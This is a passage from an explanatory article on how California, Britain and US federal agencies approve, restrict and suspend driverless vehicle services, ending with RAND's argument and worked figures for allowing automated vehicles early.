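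Under the deployment rules, the DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules do not define this risk numerically or mention a human benchmark. The DMV could therefore refuse a fleet with one dangerous fault even if it crashes less often than human drivers do, or approve one whose record is far too short for such a comparison. This flexibility is sensible given how little 50,000 miles can show, but it makes decisions hard for outsiders to predict or challenge.

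Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no end date. A company that doesn't change its service therefore never has to justify it again, and the DMV depends on the monthly and quarterly reports to learn whether the service has deteriorated.

#### Changes that need approval

A company must apply again before it adds an area, road type or vehicle model, changes its hours, removes a restriction, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For a commercial service, it submits an updated safety case and drives at least 25,000 test miles. The minimum is the same for adding a quiet suburb as for moving onto freeways, which is much riskier. Raising the top speed from 35 to 50 miles per hour doubles a car's kinetic energy but does not by itself require approval, because the increase is not more than 15 miles per hour.

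The list does not include new software. A release such as the one that caused Waymo's school bus fault could go into every car without a new application, as long as the company kept to the same streets, hours and vehicles. Requiring approval for each release would be impractical because the software changes often, and it would delay fixes as well as faulty releases. Without that requirement, though, the company decides what software drives the cars once the DMV has approved where and how they operate.

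### Restrictions and suspensions

Before 2026, the DMV's best-known response to a serious problem was suspending Cruise's driverless permits outright in 2023. The new rules let it impose narrower limits.

| Limit | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Fewer vehicles in an area | Reduce the number of incidents while the DMV investigates |
| A smaller operational design domain | Keep vehicles off freeways or out of bad weather |
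| Shorter hours | Keep vehicles off the road at school drop-off times |
| A person in the vehicle | Allow someone to take over when the system fails |

The California DMV's announcement also mentions limits on speed. The adopted text does not name speed, but its list is open-ended, so the DMV can presumably limit speed too.

These limits suit different problems. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents but leaves each remaining car as dangerous as before, so it is most useful when nobody yet knows the cause. Once the cause is known, a limit on roads or hours can remove most of the danger and leave the rest of the service running. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the streets during school bus hours, Waymo refused, but California's DMV could order a limit like that in its own state.

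Normally the DMV must give 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits for an investigation to finish. It does not have to show that the company's crash rate has risen.

The DMV needs much less evidence to restrict a service than a company needs to show that the service is safe. This is reasonable because one event can reveal a fault that every car shares, even after a million uneventful miles.

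The DMV can also suspend a permit if a company gives it incorrect or misleading information, including in the regular data reports. It can do so immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its system. After the Cruise case, this may be the most important power in the rules, because the department has to judge nearly everything from what companies tell it.

The DMV can also immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving system, though this power may have limited effect. Waymo had installed its first school bus fix on every car more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so a suspension limited to unrepaired cars would have covered none of them.

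Once a company satisfies the DMV that it has dealt with the problem, the DMV must lift the restriction. The rules set no minimum mileage for showing this, although it took further driving to reveal that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped school buses after the first fix.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles.

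The phrase resembles Britain's careless driving law, which compares a driver's conduct with that expected of a competent and careful person. It sets a higher standard than average driving, and it would be easier to explain to the public than "unreasonable risk".

Comparing a driverless vehicle with careful drivers is much harder than comparing it with ordinary traffic, because careful drivers have no known crash rate. A British regulator would need something like Waymo's model of an attentive driver to test how the vehicle reacts to danger, plus a separate judgment about whether the vehicle creates danger itself. Crash rates would be more useful for judging whether driverless vehicles make roads safer, since they show whether a service has fewer crashes than the traffic it replaces.

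The Act also makes a company responsible for its vehicles' driving after approval, requires the government to monitor their performance, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify important safety information. In 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from 2026, so there has been little chance to test the standard in practice.

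### Federal rules in the United States

Neither permit system has a federal equivalent. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags but include no test of how well an automated system drives. A company that installs its system in an ordinary, compliant car needs no federal approval of the system's driving before carrying passengers.

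Some standards assume that a human driver will use a steering wheel and pedals, so a vehicle without them may not comply. Its manufacturer can ask for an exemption, which as of 2025 covered up to 2,500 vehicles a year. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several of these standards for vehicles without manual controls. The changes would remove an obstacle to building such vehicles, but would not require a test of how well they drive.

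In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program that came closer to California's approach. Companies would supply operating data and have independent assessors examine their safety cases and safety management. The independent assessment would have gone further than California's rules, which let the DMV decide whether to use outside experts. But because the program was voluntary, a company with a weak safety case could have stayed out.

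NHTSA investigates and recalls vehicles after they are in service, as it did in the school bus case, so any decision before then falls to the states.

### The argument for allowing vehicles early

Strict conditions can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare allowing automated vehicles in the United States once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the model under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the technology would improve and spread. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

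A simplified example shows how waiting for safer automated vehicles can lead to more deaths. Human drivers kill about 36,000 people a year in the United States. Suppose automated vehicles take over a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise cause 3,600 deaths a year. If they are 10 percent safer, they save 360 lives a year. Waiting 15 years for a system that is 90 percent safer would therefore mean 5,400 more deaths, and the later system would not make up for them if the early vehicles would have become equally safe by then.

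The result depends on how an early launch affects later progress. If experience on the road brought the 90 percent system five years sooner, it would save another 14,400 lives. If an early disaster turned the public against the technology and delayed that system by two years, 6,480 more people would die, which is more than the early launch had saved. Cruise shows that a company can suffer such a setback, although Waymo continued to expand after Cruise closed.

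The policy also assumes that someone can tell when vehicles are 10 percent safer than human drivers. Showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take about 22 billion miles of driving, by the method RAND used for its earlier mileage estimates. No company could drive that far before launch, so a regulator who adopted the 10 percent rule would be relying on simulation, injury rates and the safety case. Vehicles that were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers could look just as safe on that evidence.

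The argument for launching early is much stronger for Waymo than it was for the hypothetical vehicles of 2017, because Waymo's injury rate is well under half the human rate on every reasonable benchmark. If a company has only just finished its 50,000 miles of testing, nobody knows whether an early launch would save lives or cause more deaths.

A limited launch can reduce that uncertainty at modest risk. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's did in late 2025, a fleet of 100 covers 5.2 million miles in a year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about 39. The regulator would probably recognize the dangerous fleet well before the year ended. By then it would have caused perhaps 10 or 20 more injury crashes than human drivers, while a fleet of 2,000 would have caused 20 times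 as many additional crashes in the same period.
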